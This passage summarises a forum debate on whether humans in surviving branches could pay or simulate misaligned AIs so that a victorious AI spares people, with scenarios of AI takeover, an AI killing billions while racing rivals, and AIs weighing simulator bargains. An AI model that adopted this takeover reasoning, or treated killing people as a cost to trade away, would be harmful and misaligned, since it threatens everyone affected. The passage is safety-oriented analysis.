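Soares also doubted that winners could distinguish the civilisations that had really been lost from the vastly greater number that were merely plausible. He withdrew this argument after Matolcsi challenged him to a bet. Winners could watch real alien species until one was about to lose control of its AI. They also don't need to know what any particular AI wants. If AIs that want paperclips rule one in a million lost branches, and each winning branch picks a kind of AI at random in the same proportions, then one in a million winning branches will make paperclips. In total, what the AIs receive matches what they give up, just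 as it would if there were only one kind of AI.

A more serious problem is that humans may not be the only ones offering rewards. Lucius Bushnaq, in the discussion beneath *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, notes that a victorious AI could also run simulations, and reward young AIs for pursuing their own goals without sparing anyone. If humans rarely win, it would also have far more resources than they do. Matolcsi answers that most of the resources would go to the reward. An AI that values every planet equally would not give up several planets to get one more, whereas many people would give up several to save the Earth. This answer works if the rival is an AI that wants the Earth only as raw material, but not if the rival has some special use for the Earth or for humans.

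Soares thinks the buyers would more likely be aliens in our own universe. An AI could scan people's brains before killing them and later sell the scans to a species it met in space. The buyers might recreate the people out of kindness or for purposes of their own. Even humans in surviving branches might prefer to recreate the lost people in their own branch. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where the proposal appeared, is not sure that he would rather save the Earth in a lost branch than build another one in his own, which seems much easier. Another commenter suggests paying the AI only to kill everyone painlessly and then simulating the same people elsewhere. This may be the better purchase for someone who thinks copies are as good as the originals, but it would not satisfy someone who wants the people in the lost branch to go on living there.

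### Whether either side would keep the bargain

People in the surviving branches would have to pay long after the danger had passed. Wei Dai doubts that anything we do now could bind them, and compares such a promise to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult might well keep a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of his wealth that way. Turchin adds that a young AI, unsure whether it would be paid, might put the chance at 50%. The offer would then have to be twice as large as if payment were certain, which makes little difference if the original price is a few billionths of the survivors' resources.

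It is more doubtful that the AI would accept the bargain. Matolcsi admits that the AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it has never seen. Soares argues that an AI concerned with its own experiences would treat the simulations as a threat and ignore them, since giving in would invite more threats. Matolcsi tries to keep the simulations from being a threat by making even uncooperative AIs glad to have existed.

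A bargain might also come too late for most people. An AI racing its rivals to take over could kill billions if that made success more likely, because a few planets matter little compared with the universe. Matolcsi agrees with an estimate that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions.

The participants' conclusions differ widely. Matolcsi thinks his argument is a strong case against being more than 80% confident that AI will kill literally everyone. Soares says people should expect "oblivion". Greenblatt guesses that there is a 35% chance that insurance schemes will matter, or 20% on Soares's more pessimistic view of the danger, though both men think kindness is more likely than trade to save people. James Faville puts the chance of substantial survival through insurance at 30%, if humanity does not survive in some way that takes fewer resources. These figures measure somewhat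 different things, and none of them comes from a model of how an actual AI would reason. In 2025 Matolcsi said that he would now write much of the post differently but still thought deals between nearby branches were a workable first step.

### What a small reserve is worth

If Earth supported ten billion people per generation for a billion years, about 4 × 10¹⁷ people would live in total. On the additive view, that is far better than extinction if their lives are good, but still negligible compared with what humanity could have done with the rest of the reachable universe.

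On the additive view, winners also have no reason to pay. Suppose the value of a future is proportional to the resources its people control, and flourishing is worth 100. A reserve is worth at most 100c, so buying one in every lost branch gains at most 100c(1 − p). Winners lose exactly this much at the minimum price and more at any higher price. In practice the reserve would be worth far less than 100c, because most of the cost is the AI's delay, not the planet people keep. Matolcsi accepts that the trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian.

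He wants it anyway because he does not want his friends and their children to be killed. Suppose someone gives the survival of present people and their communities enough weight to value a reserve at 5. With c at 10⁻⁹ and p at 0.1, reserves in the lost branches add 4.5 to the weighted sum, and the resources given up for them subtract about 10⁻⁷. If p is only 10⁻⁶, the reserves add almost 5. The loss stays about the same because each winning branch gives up far more, but winning branches have far less total weight. By this person's values, the trade gains far more than it gives up whenever it is possible.

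Habryka objects to describing a takeover mainly in terms of the people it kills, arguing that losing humanity's future would be vastly worse than losing a few billion lives. Greenblatt is not sure that most people would agree if humans kept the solar system. They disagree about how bad degraded survival is when the survivors live well but have lost almost everything they might have achieved.

### Paying for survival worse than extinction

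The same mechanism could keep people alive in terrible conditions. It gives an AI a reason to do whatever the highest bidder wants with humans, and some bidders may want things that no human would choose. Soares mentions that aliens might buy people and twist them to suit the aliens' own preferences. If extinction counts as 0 and a reserve is worth 5 when it goes well and −50 when it is hellish, a 10% chance of the hellish outcome is enough to make extinction better.

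People in the simulations would live through a takeover, and the AI might kill them. Matolcsi would prefer to use actors, or characters that behave like people but feel nothing. If that let the AI detect the simulation, he would simulate people who can feel and give them an afterlife good enough to make them glad to have existed. But some suffering may be impossible to compensate for, and a less scrupulous simulator could omit the afterlife.

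Trade could also prevent hellish survival. Suppose the AIs in the lost branches would create futures worth −50, and the winners could give them resources in exchange for leaving those branches empty. With p at 0.1, preventing those futures would be worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, while giving up everything in the winning branches would lose only 10. Even a total utilitarian should then be willing to trade. Matolcsi suggests offering such AIs much more than a few planets to give up their worst aims. But being ready to make such trades could encourage others to threaten suffering to get resources. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks acausal trade may be frightening enough that people should promise only to think carefully about it later.

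### Whether to accept more risk

If lost branches might get a reserve, losing control of AI is somewhat less bad. Without reserves, moving one percentage point of weight from lost branches to winning ones adds 1 to the weighted sum. If every lost branch has a reserve worth 5, the same shift adds 0.95. On the additive view, that difference is too small to matter. Someone who cared only about keeping present people alive would have more reason to worry less about losing control, but only if they were confident that the reserve would exist and that most people would live to see it.

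Taking more risk also raises the minimum offer needed to secure the reserve. If the winning weight falls from 10% to one in a million, that offer rises about 110,000-fold. Habryka points out that people's bargaining power in this trade comes entirely from the branches where they succeed, so the trade multiplies the benefits of success without changing which actions are best. Matolcsi likewise warns against complacency, because if people in every branch relied on rescue from others, fewer branches would be able to rescue anyone.
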